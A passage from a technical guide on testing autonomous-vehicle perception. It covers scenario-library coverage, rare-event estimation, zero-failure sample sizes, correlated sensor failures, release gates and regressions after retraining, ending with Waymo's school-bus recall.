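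There is little published evidence on whether simulation changes test verdicts. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only eight measured pass/fail or disengagement rates. A manufacturer should therefore run its own paired tests for each failure class, including some encounters close to the pass limit, where a small difference can change the verdict.

### Does the library match the intended ODD?

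Exposure data show how often the car meets each condition on the road. The library does not need the same proportions. It should contain far more fog than the road does, because a few foggy encounters would be too few to test anything. But engineers need to know both proportions before they can turn a library score into an estimate for the road:

estimated road miss rate = Σ_*c* *w_c* × *m_c*

Here *w_c* is the share of road encounters in condition *c*, and *m_c* is the detector's miss rate in that condition. The figures below are invented.

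| Condition | Share of library | Share of road encounters | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 40% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Night, dry | 30% | 15% | 2% |
| Rain | 20% | 4.9% | 4% |
| Fog | 10% | 0.1% | 20% |

The average miss rate is 3.6% over the library, but the estimate for the road is 0.9%. The separate result for fog is still needed because it may justify excluding fog from the ODD.

Exposure should be counted in encounters rather than kilometres, because an empty motorway at night adds many kilometres of darkness but no pedestrians. Weather records and traffic counts can supply part of the data, and the fleet can supply the rest if its cars save recordings at random times. Recordings saved by triggers over-represent unusual events, so they are unsuitable. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about scenarios that testers select to expose failures.

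Engineers also have to compare combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, and the recordings within each cell. If all the night recordings come from lit streets, the 2% miss rate does not apply to unlit country roads, and reweighting cannot correct that. Random road recordings can reveal the problem if engineers compare street lighting, distance and clothing within each cell. Public statistics rarely include such details, so this part of the comparison usually depends on the manufacturer's own data.

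### How much is still unseen?

Exposure data cannot give the frequency of something that nobody has recorded, but the rare events in a log give a clue. Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 unusual events, such as objects on the carriageway, and engineers have sorted them into types. Sixty of the events belong to types that occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953, is

probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n* = 60 / 2,000 = 3%

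where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* the number of events.

To see why this works, remove one event from the log at random. Its type is new to the remaining log only if it occurred once, which is true of 60 events in 2,000. The algebra leads to the same result. If type *i* has probability *p_i*, the chance that it is absent from *n* events and then occurs next is *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)^*n*. Adding this up over all types gives the expected probability of a new type. The expected number of types seen once, divided by *n*, is

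Σ_*i* *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)^(*n* − 1)

which differs only in the exponent and is therefore almost equal for a large log.

If the 2,000 events came from 100,000 kilometres of driving, the fleet should encounter a new type about every 1,700 kilometres at first. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate is about 0.61 / *n*. For 2,000 events, that is a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so a true share of 1% or 5% is plausible.

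One example of a type is rarely enough for a test. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the general principle, which also covers types that have occurred once, twice or more. If 35 types occurred exactly twice, the chance that the next event belongs to a type seen only once is about 2 × 35 / 2,000 = 3.5%. Adding the 3% for new types, about 6.5% of future events would belong to types with at most one example in the log. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to machine learning by setting a minimum number of examples per type.

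The estimate assumes that events are independent and come from one unchanging mix. Several common practices break these assumptions:

- **Counting one object repeatedly.** If two cars pass the same mattress, the log contains two events but only one object. Suppose 30 of the 35 types that seem to occur twice are really one object each. Merging their events leaves 1,970 events and 90 types seen once, and the estimate rises to 4.6%.
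- **Changing the types.** Sorting every deer, toad and badger under "animal" reduces the number of types seen once without any change on the road. Engineers should fix the list of distinctions before they count.
- **Logging only what a trigger detects.** The 3% then applies to events that set off the trigger. Silent misses remain outside the estimate.
- **Driving somewhere new.** A log from a desert city gives no information about how often trams or snow ploughs appear in a northern one.

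Engineers need a fresh log for a new city. If 24 of the first 200 unusual events there are of types missing from the library, the library fails to cover about 12% of the city's unusual events, regardless of the estimate from the old log. A manufacturer can collect the new log with human drivers before it offers automated driving in the city.

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the question of when a collection of scenario types is complete as a coupon collector's problem, like estimating how many packets someone must buy to get every card in a set. The number of events needed depends heavily on the frequency of the rarest type. If every type makes up at least one event in 1,000, about 9,900 independent events give a 95% chance of having seen them all. If the rarest makes up one in 10,000, it takes about 122,000.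 Nobody knows how rare the rarest type really is, so the guarantee covers only types at least as common as the assumed minimum.

De Gelder and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover the ODD. De Gelder's earlier work on completeness estimates how accurately the data describe the range of speeds and distances within one type of scenario, such as a car cutting in. These measures help to decide whether to record more cut-ins, but they provide little information about scenario types that nobody has defined.

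Philip Koopman's heavy-tail argument is more pessimistic. Suppose two cities each produce one dangerous surprise per 1,000 kilometres. The first city has ten types of surprise, and the second has 10,000 equally rare types. After 100,000 kilometres, engineers have encountered about 100 surprises in each city and fixed every type they encountered. In the first city they have almost certainly seen all ten types, so the surprises stop. In the second they have seen about 1% of the types, so the rate falls by about 1%.

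The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish these cities once the log is fairly large, since it would be close to zero in the first and about 99% in the second. Bernhard (2024) notes in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving* that recordings grow repetitive as their volume increases, while dangerous situations remain rare. If the estimated share of new types stops falling as the log grows, adding each new type to the library is not enough. The car then needs a general defence, such as detecting obstacles without classifying them.

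The Good-Turing estimate is the most practical of these measures for a release decision because it does not require guessing the number of types. However, it does not account for severity, so a 3% share of new types might consist of harmless litter or include a collapsed bridge.

### Does the library detect bad models?

A dangerous detector can pass a library's tests even when the labels are correct and the scenes are realistic. Engineers can check for this by seeding faults, which means damaging a working system in a known way, and then running the library on the damaged system to see whether it fails.

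| Seeded fault | How to create it | What should fail |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian in 20 goes undetected | Delete whole tracks from the output | Share of encounters passed |
| Speed estimate resets when a label changes | Alter the tracker | Track stability |
| Camera tilted by half a degree | Change the calibration | Position limits |
| No wheelchair users in the training data | Retrain without those images | Score for wheelchair users |
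| Visibility warning arrives 3 seconds late | Delay the alarm | Warning time |

Most of these faults need no retraining, so a team can try dozens in a few days. The undamaged system has to pass the same tests, because a library that fails every system would appear to detect every fault. For faults that do require retraining, engineers should first retrain the normal model several times with different random starting values. A damaged model counts as detected only if its score falls outside the range of the normal models' scores.

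If the library detects 16 of 20 seeded faults, the four it misses are more useful than the 80% detection rate. They may show that a slice has too few entries. With 200 pedestrian encounters, for example, a fault that hides one pedestrian in 500 has only a 33% chance of causing any misses. Or the slice may have enough entries but a pass criterion that ignores the error, as when a test checks whether an object was detected but not whether its speed was correct.

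There is little published evidence on seeded faults in driving perception. In the closest example here, an experiment by Kim and colleagues, an ordinary test set exposed fewer than half of the faulty image classifiers. A normal test set may therefore miss damaged models, although classifying single images is much simpler than tracking pedestrians. Seeded faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones, so a high detection rate is weaker evidence than a low one.

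A related check is whether the library correctly ranks models whose order of quality is already known, such as an old release, its successor and a version trained on a tenth of the data. The models should include pairs that are close in quality. In *SO-101 Bench*, comparisons between control systems in simulation also held on real robots, although simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. Similarly, a library may be reliable for choosing between two versions but give a misleading estimate of how either performs on the road.

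A library can lose its ability to expose bad models over time. If test images leak into the training set, a bad model may pass from memory. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a way to find leaks by giving every image a short fingerprint, similar for similar images, and comparing the fingerprints in the training and test sets. This method is less suited to finding different views of the same street. When Lindström and colleagues split nuScenes so that training and testing used separate areas, MapTRv2 scored 26.6% on real images, compared with 64.5% on the original split, in which the areas overlap. The test scenes also differed, but a gap of that size suggests that the original split greatly overstated how well the model maps unfamiliar streets.

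Changing the system can have the same effect as a leak. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that testing with recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that every new system needs new test cases. A recording that exposed the old detector's weakness in low sun may be easy for its replacement, which could struggle with wet roads instead. Engineers should therefore repeat the seeded faults after each major redesign and search again for failures specific to the new system.

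The last check is whether library scores predict failures on the road. For each release, engineers can compare the share of library encounters passed with the number of confirmed perception failures per 100,000 kilometres driven. Convincing evidence takes years to collect. With only four releases, the rankings by library score and by road failure rate would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The comparison also excludes releases that fail badly in the library, because they never reach the road, and routes may change between versions, which could alter the failure rate.

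Comparing results by slice gives an answer sooner. For example, the library may predict that one release will miss pedestrians most often at night in rain, then in low sun, then on unlit roads. Engineers can review random road recordings from each condition and check whether the miss rates follow that order. They need labels from people or independent sensors, because a car's own log does not contain the pedestrians it missed.

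Manufacturers rarely publish such comparisons. Liao and colleagues found that detection scores correlated with collisions in a simulator, but this does not show whether library scores predict failures on the road. Until a manufacturer has its own road results, it should treat a high library score as evidence only that the detector handles the situations in the library, and base any claim about road safety on separate evidence.

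## Working out how much testing is enough

A detector may pass every test in a valid library by luck. Luck becomes less plausible as the detector passes more tests, and its probability is easy to calculate if the encounters are independent and come from ordinary driving. Perception tests rarely meet either condition, so engineers have to correct for dependence between encounters and for differences from ordinary driving.

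### Tests without a failure

Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians, independently in each encounter. The chance that it detects all of *n* pedestrians is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, a team needs enough encounters to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1%, this gives −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 encounters without a miss. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. When *p* is small, the answer is close to 3 / *p*. The 95% means that a detector that misses 1% or more of encounters has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% chance that a detector that passed misses fewer than 1%.

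Survey-style sample sizes are too small to check a 1% limit. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, ran 385 of 204,000 possible hardware-fault configurations to get a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That margin is reasonable for comparing types of fault but far too coarse for a limit this low.

A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. The plan can allow a few misses in exchange for more encounters.

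| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it repeats the 299-encounter test with new encounters until the unchanged detector passes, a detector with a 1% miss rate has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) recommends against extending a failed test for the same reason. Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting limits for stopping at any point. Their main benefit is that a miss does not force a restart. At 99% confidence, the standard sequential test can finish sooner than a zero-failure test only if it is set to reject about 92% of the good systems it is designed to recognise.

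Tuning the detector on the test encounters also invalidates the bound. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) set the decision threshold after the test, at the value that just avoids every failure, and warn that this can make the reliability estimate too optimistic. A team that lowers its detector's confidence threshold until it detects all 299 pedestrians needs to test it on 299 new ones to support the claim.

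The confidence level is also a choice. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 uses 67% in its example and sets no minimum. Compared with 67%, a confidence level of 95% requires 2.7 times as much testing, and 99% requires 4.2 times as much. Bayesian methods, which combine the test results with a prior belief about the miss rate, can reduce the amount of testing required. One common prior lowers it from about 3 / *p* to 1.9 / *p*, but only because that prior already gives more weight to low miss rates. Betschinske and colleagues advise using a flat prior, which gives 3 / *p* again, until there is an accepted way to turn earlier knowledge into a prior.

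### The same bound for 1,728 combinations

Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of the 1,728 combinations in Hawkins's table of conditions would take 1,728 × 299 = 516,672 encounters. A detector that misses 0.01% of signs would miss about 52 in that many encounters, so it would almost certainly fail a rule that allows no misses. Teams therefore have to pool combinations, model them or test some more thoroughly than others.

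Pooling means making the claim for a group of combinations. If engineers group the table by rain and fog alone, they get 16 groups and need 16 × 299 = 4,784 encounters. But each group contains 108 combinations, and if these are equally common, the group can meet the 1% limit even when the detector misses every sign in one combination.

A statistical model can use results from all the tested combinations to predict the miss rate in those with few tests, as long as it includes every important interaction. A logistic regression, for example, can estimate how much each level of rain, fog or glare changes the odds of a miss. It needs a separate effect for each level because a straight line can't fit a network that detects signs in light and heavy rain but not in moderate rain. With separate effects for the levels of all six features, the model has 16 parameters, and adding every interaction between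 two features brings the total to 109. Engineers can check whether an important interaction is missing by leaving out some well-tested combinations and comparing the model's predictions with the results.

The third option is to put most tests where a miss would be likely or severe. Equal numbers per combination are not always better than ordinary driving, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show with a simple model. Suppose a team can afford 1,728 encounters and a fault affects only one combination. Equal allocation gives that combination one test. Random driving gives it about 17 if it makes up 1% of encounters, but probably none if it makes up one in 100,000. A sensible plan therefore includes both random road encounters and extra tests of rare, dangerous combinations. (Neither covers types of scenario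 that are missing from the table.)

### Frames, encounters and drives

The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, measures how much information a test loses because successive frames are so similar:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between groups, which here are encounters. With 20 frames per encounter and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. A test with 20,000 frames from 1,000 encounters then provides as much information as about 1,900 independent frames. If the detector misses 2% of frames, the margin of error is about 0.63 percentage points. Treating all 20,000 frames as independent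 would give 0.19.

The correlation has to be calculated from the pass/fail results. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that using the correlation between the underlying scores, such as detector confidence, can give the wrong answer. In one experiment, 1,000 data points gave the same precision as 217 independent ones for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. According to the paper, the corrected number describes precision and is not an exact replacement for the sample size in a guarantee.

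For a zero-failure claim, it is safer to count encounters than frames. A thousand encounters without a miss support a miss rate below about 0.3% per encounter. Treating their 20,000 frames as independent would give 0.015%, which is 20 times too low and is a rate per frame, not per encounter. According to *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, a rate per frame limits a hazard only if engineers can link it to the probability of a whole sequence of errors.

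Encounters can also be correlated, because encounters on the same drive share weather, streets and camera calibration. With 50 encounters per drive and a correlation of just 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so each drive gives about half as much information as 50 independent encounters would. Many short drives on different days therefore give more information than a few long ones, and replaying a recording with the same software adds none.

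### From a hard test set to the road

Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 8% in fog, and fog accounts for 1% of encounters. Weighting these rates by exposure, as in the library check, gives a road miss rate of 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 8% = 0.575%. On a test set that is half fog, the detector misses 4.25%. A team needs both numbers, as a comparison of two possible updates shows.

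| Version | Clear | Fog | Road estimate | Half-fog test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.5% | 8% | 0.575% | 4.25% |
| Update A | 0.5% | 4% | 0.535% | 2.25% |
| Update B | 0.7% | 4% | 0.733% | 2.35% |

Update A halves the misses in fog, an improvement that is obvious on the hard test set but barely changes the road estimate. Update B would miss more pedestrians on the road than the current version, even though it does almost as well as Update A on the hard set.

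The accuracy of the road estimate depends on the exposure data. If fog could account for between 0.5% and 3% of encounters, the estimate ranges from 0.54% to 0.73%, before allowing for uncertainty in the miss rates. Engineers can calculate a cautious limit by using an upper bound for each input. If fog accounts for at most 3% of encounters, and the miss rates are at most 13% in fog and 0.8% in clear weather, the road rate is at most 0.97 × 0.8% + 0.03 × 13% = 1.17%, about twice the original estimate. If each bound has 98% confidence, all three hold with at least 94% confidence. Zhao and colleagues add that exposure changes over time, for example because of new roads and roadworks, so the weights need updating.

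*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) estimates the number of obstacles per kilometre and the chance of missing each one from separate data, which can greatly reduce the driving needed. If a detector finds the chain in all 299 independent staged encounters, its miss rate is below 1%. At the earlier illustrative rate of two chains per million kilometres, that means fewer than 0.02 missed chains per million kilometres. Showing this by driving would take about 150 million kilometres without a missed chain. If the team has 95% confidence in each estimate, it has at least 90% confidence in their product. The reduction in driving depends on the staged chains being as hard to detect as real ones.

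Simulation can supply many more encounters, but these make estimates more precise only for the simulator. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 50,000 simulated runs give a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. The 500 road runs contain 17 near misses, or 3.4%, with an interval of roughly 1.8% to 5.0%. Another 50,000 simulated runs would not narrow the road interval.

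### Importance sampling

Importance sampling over-represents dangerous conditions on purpose and corrects for it afterwards. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of condition *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, then

estimated road miss rate = (1 / *n*) × Σ_*i* miss_*i* × *p*(*x_i*) / *q*(*x_i*)

where miss_*i* is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector fails only in dense fog, where it misses 20% of pedestrians, and dense fog makes up 0.1% of encounters. A thousand random encounters would include about one in dense fog and probably no misses. If half of the thousand are in dense fog, the team should see about 100 misses, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%, which is correct, with a standard error of about a tenth of that value. Random sampling would need about 555,000 encounters for the same precision.

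The method works badly when the test under-represents a condition that turns out to matter. If tunnels make up 10% of road encounters but 1% of the test, each miss in a tunnel has a weight of 10, and a single one raises the estimate by one percentage point. Engineers also need to know *q*. They cannot simply reweight the failures that adaptive stress testing finds, because the search changes its sampling as it learns. For now, importance sampling is mainly a method for simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of it with real test drives, where a route has too many properties to describe as one distribution.

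Another way to estimate rare failures is to measure how close ordinary encounters come to failing and extrapolate. Extreme value analysis does this by fitting a probability distribution to the most extreme measurements, such as the shortest distances between cars. Betschinske and colleagues report that it predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than a zero-failure test needs, but the results depended heavily on the choice of measure. The method has a further weakness when applied to perception, because late detections may follow a smooth distribution, but a wheelchair user whom the detector never finds has no detection distance to include.

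### Choosing which recordings to label

Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters, too many to label in full, and the car's detector and a larger offline model disagree on 2,000 of them. People label all 2,000 and find 300 misses, then label a random 2,000 of the other 98,000 and find four more. Each encounter in the random sample represents 49 of the 98,000, so the estimated total is 300 + 4 × 49 = 496 misses, or about 0.5% of all encounters.

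The estimated miss rate would be 15% using the flagged encounters alone, and 0.3% assuming the unflagged encounters contained no misses. The random sample corrects both errors, but it is the main source of uncertainty because it contains only four misses. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 0.35% to 0.8%, and labeling more unflagged encounters would narrow it.

If the team selects recordings in several rounds, it should log each recording's chance of selection in every round. Otherwise it cannot weight the results correctly, and the labels are useful only for finding failures.

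### Weak slices that are only bad luck

Suppose engineers check 500 slices, of which 20 are weak, with a test that detects 80% of weak slices and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. They will flag about 16 weak slices and 24 sound ones, so most of their investigations will be wasted.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each slice then needs a *p*-value below 0.0001 (the *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this bad if the slice is sound). This makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many weak slices. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. Engineers sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and find the last position *k* at which

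*p*-value ≤ *k* × *Q* / (number of slices)

where *Q* is the share they accept. They flag that slice and all those before it. With 500 slices and *Q* = 10%, the limits are 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0008 and so on. If the smallest *p*-values are 0.00001, 0.00015, 0.0005 and 0.0007, and all later ones exceed their limits, the procedure flags four slices. Bonferroni would flag one. For a search that leads to further tests, the less strict method is usually better.

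If all 1,728 combinations must pass before release, 95% confidence in each is enough, because a single bad combination still has at most a 5% chance of passing. A team that instead removes failing combinations from the ODD and keeps the rest needs a separate correction for lucky passes. Among 100 combinations with a miss rate of exactly 1%, about five would pass a 299-encounter test by luck and stay in the ODD. Keeping the chance of even one such error below 5% across the table would take 1,040 encounters per combination, or 1.8 million in total.

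### Sensors that fail together

Redundancy seems to greatly reduce the testing needed. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and they fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. A team could then test each channel with a few thousand encounters instead of testing the whole system with three million.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate what happens when the failures have a correlation ρ:

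probability that both miss ≈ ρ × *p* + *p*²

With *p* = 0.001 and a correlation of 0.01, the result is 0.000011, which is 11 times what it would be if the errors were independent. In their experiments with small images, pairs of networks had error correlations of 0.57 to 0.74, even with separate training data and different designs. Showing each network a different view of an object lowered the correlation, but not enough. These were toy tasks, so the numbers do not apply to cameras and lidars, but they are a good reason not to assume independence. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

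Shared conditions can create correlation even when the sensors have nothing else in common. In this invented example, fog accounts for 1% of encounters.

| | Clear | Fog | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 0.1% | 20% | 0.299% |
| Lidar misses | 0.1% | 10% | 0.199% |
| Both miss, if independent within each condition | 0.0001% | 2% | 0.0201% |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.0006%. The true rate is 34 times higher, even though the overall correlation is only about 0.08. Nearly all of the true rate comes from fog. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) requires conditional probabilities for influences that affect several errors at once.

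Some common causes are inside the car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes misaligned sensors and software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it. Engineers should list such causes and test the channels together under each one. This is often practical because joint failures are more common under these conditions. In the example, 500 foggy encounters would produce about ten joint failures.

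### How far road mileage goes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the best-known argument against relying on test drives, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

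Fleets are now much larger. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Those miles included a fatal crash in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

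The mileage is already enough to estimate Waymo's injury crash rate. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and an estimated 2.34 for human drivers. That implies about 180 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate its rate to within roughly 15%. An independent study of 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar reduction of 81%. This is strong evidence that the cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate. It is weaker evidence about other conditions, since Waymo notes that its areas have almost no snow and that the comparison does not adjust for time of day. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also quotes the institute's president as saying that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large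 expansion.

Mileage is least useful for approving a new detector, because the total covers many software versions and the latest may account for very little of it. Crashes are also a poor measure of perception, since a missed pedestrian usually does not lead to one. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly measuring a perception failure rate as low as that of fatal accidents would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than €1 trillion.

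Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a conservative Bayesian method that needs only partial prior knowledge. The method requires substantially fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's approach if there are no deaths, but once deaths occur, the required mileage is again prohibitive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also finds that each additional failure sharply increases the testing needed.

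Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and concluded that none can fully replace it. A practical plan for a new detector is to use staged, simulated and recorded encounters to bound the miss rate in each important condition, and to use road driving mainly to measure exposure to those conditions and check the predicted miss rates.

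## Using the results to release, repair and retest

A new version can have a lower miss rate than the one already in the cars and still miss a pedestrian the old version detected. The release decision therefore needs some rules that a good average cannot override, and the team should write them before seeing the results.

### The release gate

A release gate is a fixed set of conditions that a version has to meet before it reaches the fleet. The strictest condition is a blocking test, an encounter that the version must handle correctly whatever its other results. Reconstructed crashes and failures that the manufacturer has already repaired make good blocking tests. The list should be short, and the tests should be repeatable because engineers soon learn to ignore a test that fails at random.

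Every slice that matters for safety also has its own limit. The harness then compares the new version with the old one on each encounter, because two versions with the same score can miss different people.

If a version exceeds a slice limit, the manufacturer can remove that condition from the ODD or accept the weakness in writing. The acceptance should give the measured miss rate, how often cars meet the condition, what compensates for the weakness, who approved the exception and when it expires. Without an expiry date, the exception tends to become the new limit. If the manufacturer narrows the ODD, it also needs to test whether the car recognises that it has left the ODD.

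### Thirty encounters fixed, twelve broken

Suppose the current detector fails 100 of the 5,000 encounters in a library. A retrained version passes 30 of those 100 but fails 12 encounters that the current version passes.

| Slice | Encounters | Current failures | Fixed | Broken | New failures | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in rain or fog | 1,000 | 46 | 22 | 2 | 26 | 50 |
| Pedestrians at night | 628 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
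| All other slices | 3,372 | 52 | 7 | 2 | 47 | all met |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 | 30 | 12 | 82 | |

The overall improvement is probably real. If each of the 42 changed encounters had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur 0.8% of the time. This calculation, an exact McNemar test, assumes the encounters are independent. A team that looked only at the total would release the new version.

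The 12 broken encounters reverse that decision. Eight of them involve pedestrians at night. To claim a miss rate below 1% for that slice, the team can have at most two failures in 628 encounters, and the new version has nine. One of the eight broken encounters is also a blocking test, in which an adult pushes a bicycle across an unlit road.

Weighting the failures by severity leads to the same conclusion. If missing a pedestrian at night could cause a death (weight 100) and the other failures could cause injuries (weight 10), the weights of the 30 repaired failures total 29 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 390, and those of the 12 new failures total 4 × 10 + 8 × 100 = 840. Fog is also far more common in the library than on the road, so the 22 repairs in rain and fog would prevent fewer failures in practice than you would expect from the count.

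Keeping the current version while engineers repair the new one is better than releasing the new one for daytime use only. The current version already works at night, so customers would lose that function with a daytime-only release.

Before they start, engineers should check how much of the change comes from retraining alone. They can train several copies of the current model that differ only in their random starting values. If most copies fail five or six night encounters, the current version met the limit partly by luck, and the slice needs attention whatever happens to the new detector.

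### From one failure to a repair

To triage a failure, engineers first try to reproduce it with the same software, calibration and timing. If it occurs in only three of 20 runs, the cause may be a delayed or dropped frame, but the encounter still counts as failed.

Engineers can then locate the fault by working backwards from the planner. First they replace the world model with the reference objects. If the car still hits the pedestrian, the planner is at fault. If it stops, they restore the world model and give the tracker perfect boxes. If the pedestrian still disappears, that points to the tracker. Otherwise, the fault is in the detector or the sensor, and engineers look at the raw data. If people can see her clearly there, the detector should have found her.

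This procedure finds one place where a repair would be enough, but there may be others. In the Tempe crash, stable labels would have preserved the pedestrian's path, and so would a tracker that kept its history when the label changed.

Engineers next search the fleet's recordings for encounters similar to the one in which the detector failed. They also vary the original encounter in simulation, changing the clothing, distance and lighting until they know the range of conditions in which the detector fails. Suppose they collect 400 similar encounters from different streets. The repair team gets 100 of them, and a separate team keeps the other 300 hidden. If the repaired detector passes all 100 but fails 15 of the hidden ones, it has mostly learned the examples. If it passes all 300 hidden cases, its miss rate in such encounters is below 1% with 95% confidence.

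A repaired detector is a new version, so it has to go through all the release tests again. The fixed test set then includes the original failure and any related failures that are still unresolved.

### What retraining can erase

Developers usually repair a detector by training it further on the cases it missed, but this can make it worse at recognising other rare objects. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured such losses in vision-language models fine-tuned for driving. They ranked scenes from 15 sources by how rare their contents were, then checked the rarest by hand and kept 1,000 images. Each model had to name the noteworthy objects without hints. A language model scored each object as clearly perceived (1), vaguely perceived (0.5) or not perceived (0), and the average score was the tested model's recall.

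knowledge retention = recall after fine-tuning / recall before fine-tuning

Nine published driving models retained between about 30% and 74%. The best of them, RecogDrive-8B, scored 45.5 on questions about traffic, up from 42.4 for the general model it started from. But its recall of rare objects fell from 55.2% to 41.3%, a drop that a release gate testing only traffic questions would have missed.

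Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5VL-3B, in several ways.

| Version | Score on traffic questions | Recall of rare objects | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.7 | 36.8% | |
| All weights retrained | 35.4 | 23.6% | 64% |
| Small added modules (LoRA) | 22.3 | 23.8% | 65% |
| Mao and colleagues' method | 41.0 | 29.0% | 79% |

The method leaves the original weights unchanged and chooses among added modules and learned prompts to suit the scene, but it still lost about a fifth of the original recall.

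These percentages do not apply to detectors that draw boxes. The test counts an object as lost if the model does not mention it, so part of the drop could come from a change in how the models write their answers. That change is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Tang and colleagues found a similar loss when they scored a fine-tuned model's choice of action instead of its description.

Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data reduce forgetting. The published models are only weak evidence for this, because they also started from different general models. Mixing old rare examples into every retraining is still a precaution that takes little extra work. The gate should also compare detection of rare objects case by case, because average recall can stay the same when a model learns to detect geese but stops detecting strollers.

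### Running fewer regression tests

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Running the full library after every small change may take too long, so developers look for a smaller set that finds most of the same failures. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Ali grouped sections of simulated road by their shape and by how a driving model had behaved on them, then selected and ordered tests from the groups. This reduced the effort of running the tests by up to 89% and kept most of the scenarios that caused failures. It also found faults earlier than selecting tests at random, or by shape or behaviour alone.

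A reduced set that keeps most of the failing tests is enough for daily development but not for a release. If it kept 80% of them, it would miss two or three of the 12 broken encounters in the example above, and one of those could be the blocking test. The selection also depends on how an earlier model drove. Ali found that it transferred only partly from one model to another, so it may work less well after a large retraining. The evidence comes from models that steer along simulated roads, where the shape of the road matters much more than it does for detecting a wheelchair user.

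After each change, teams can run the reduced set, all blocking tests and a fresh random sample of the remaining tests. They should run the full library before every release.

### School buses: a regression that reached the road

Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after this change, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

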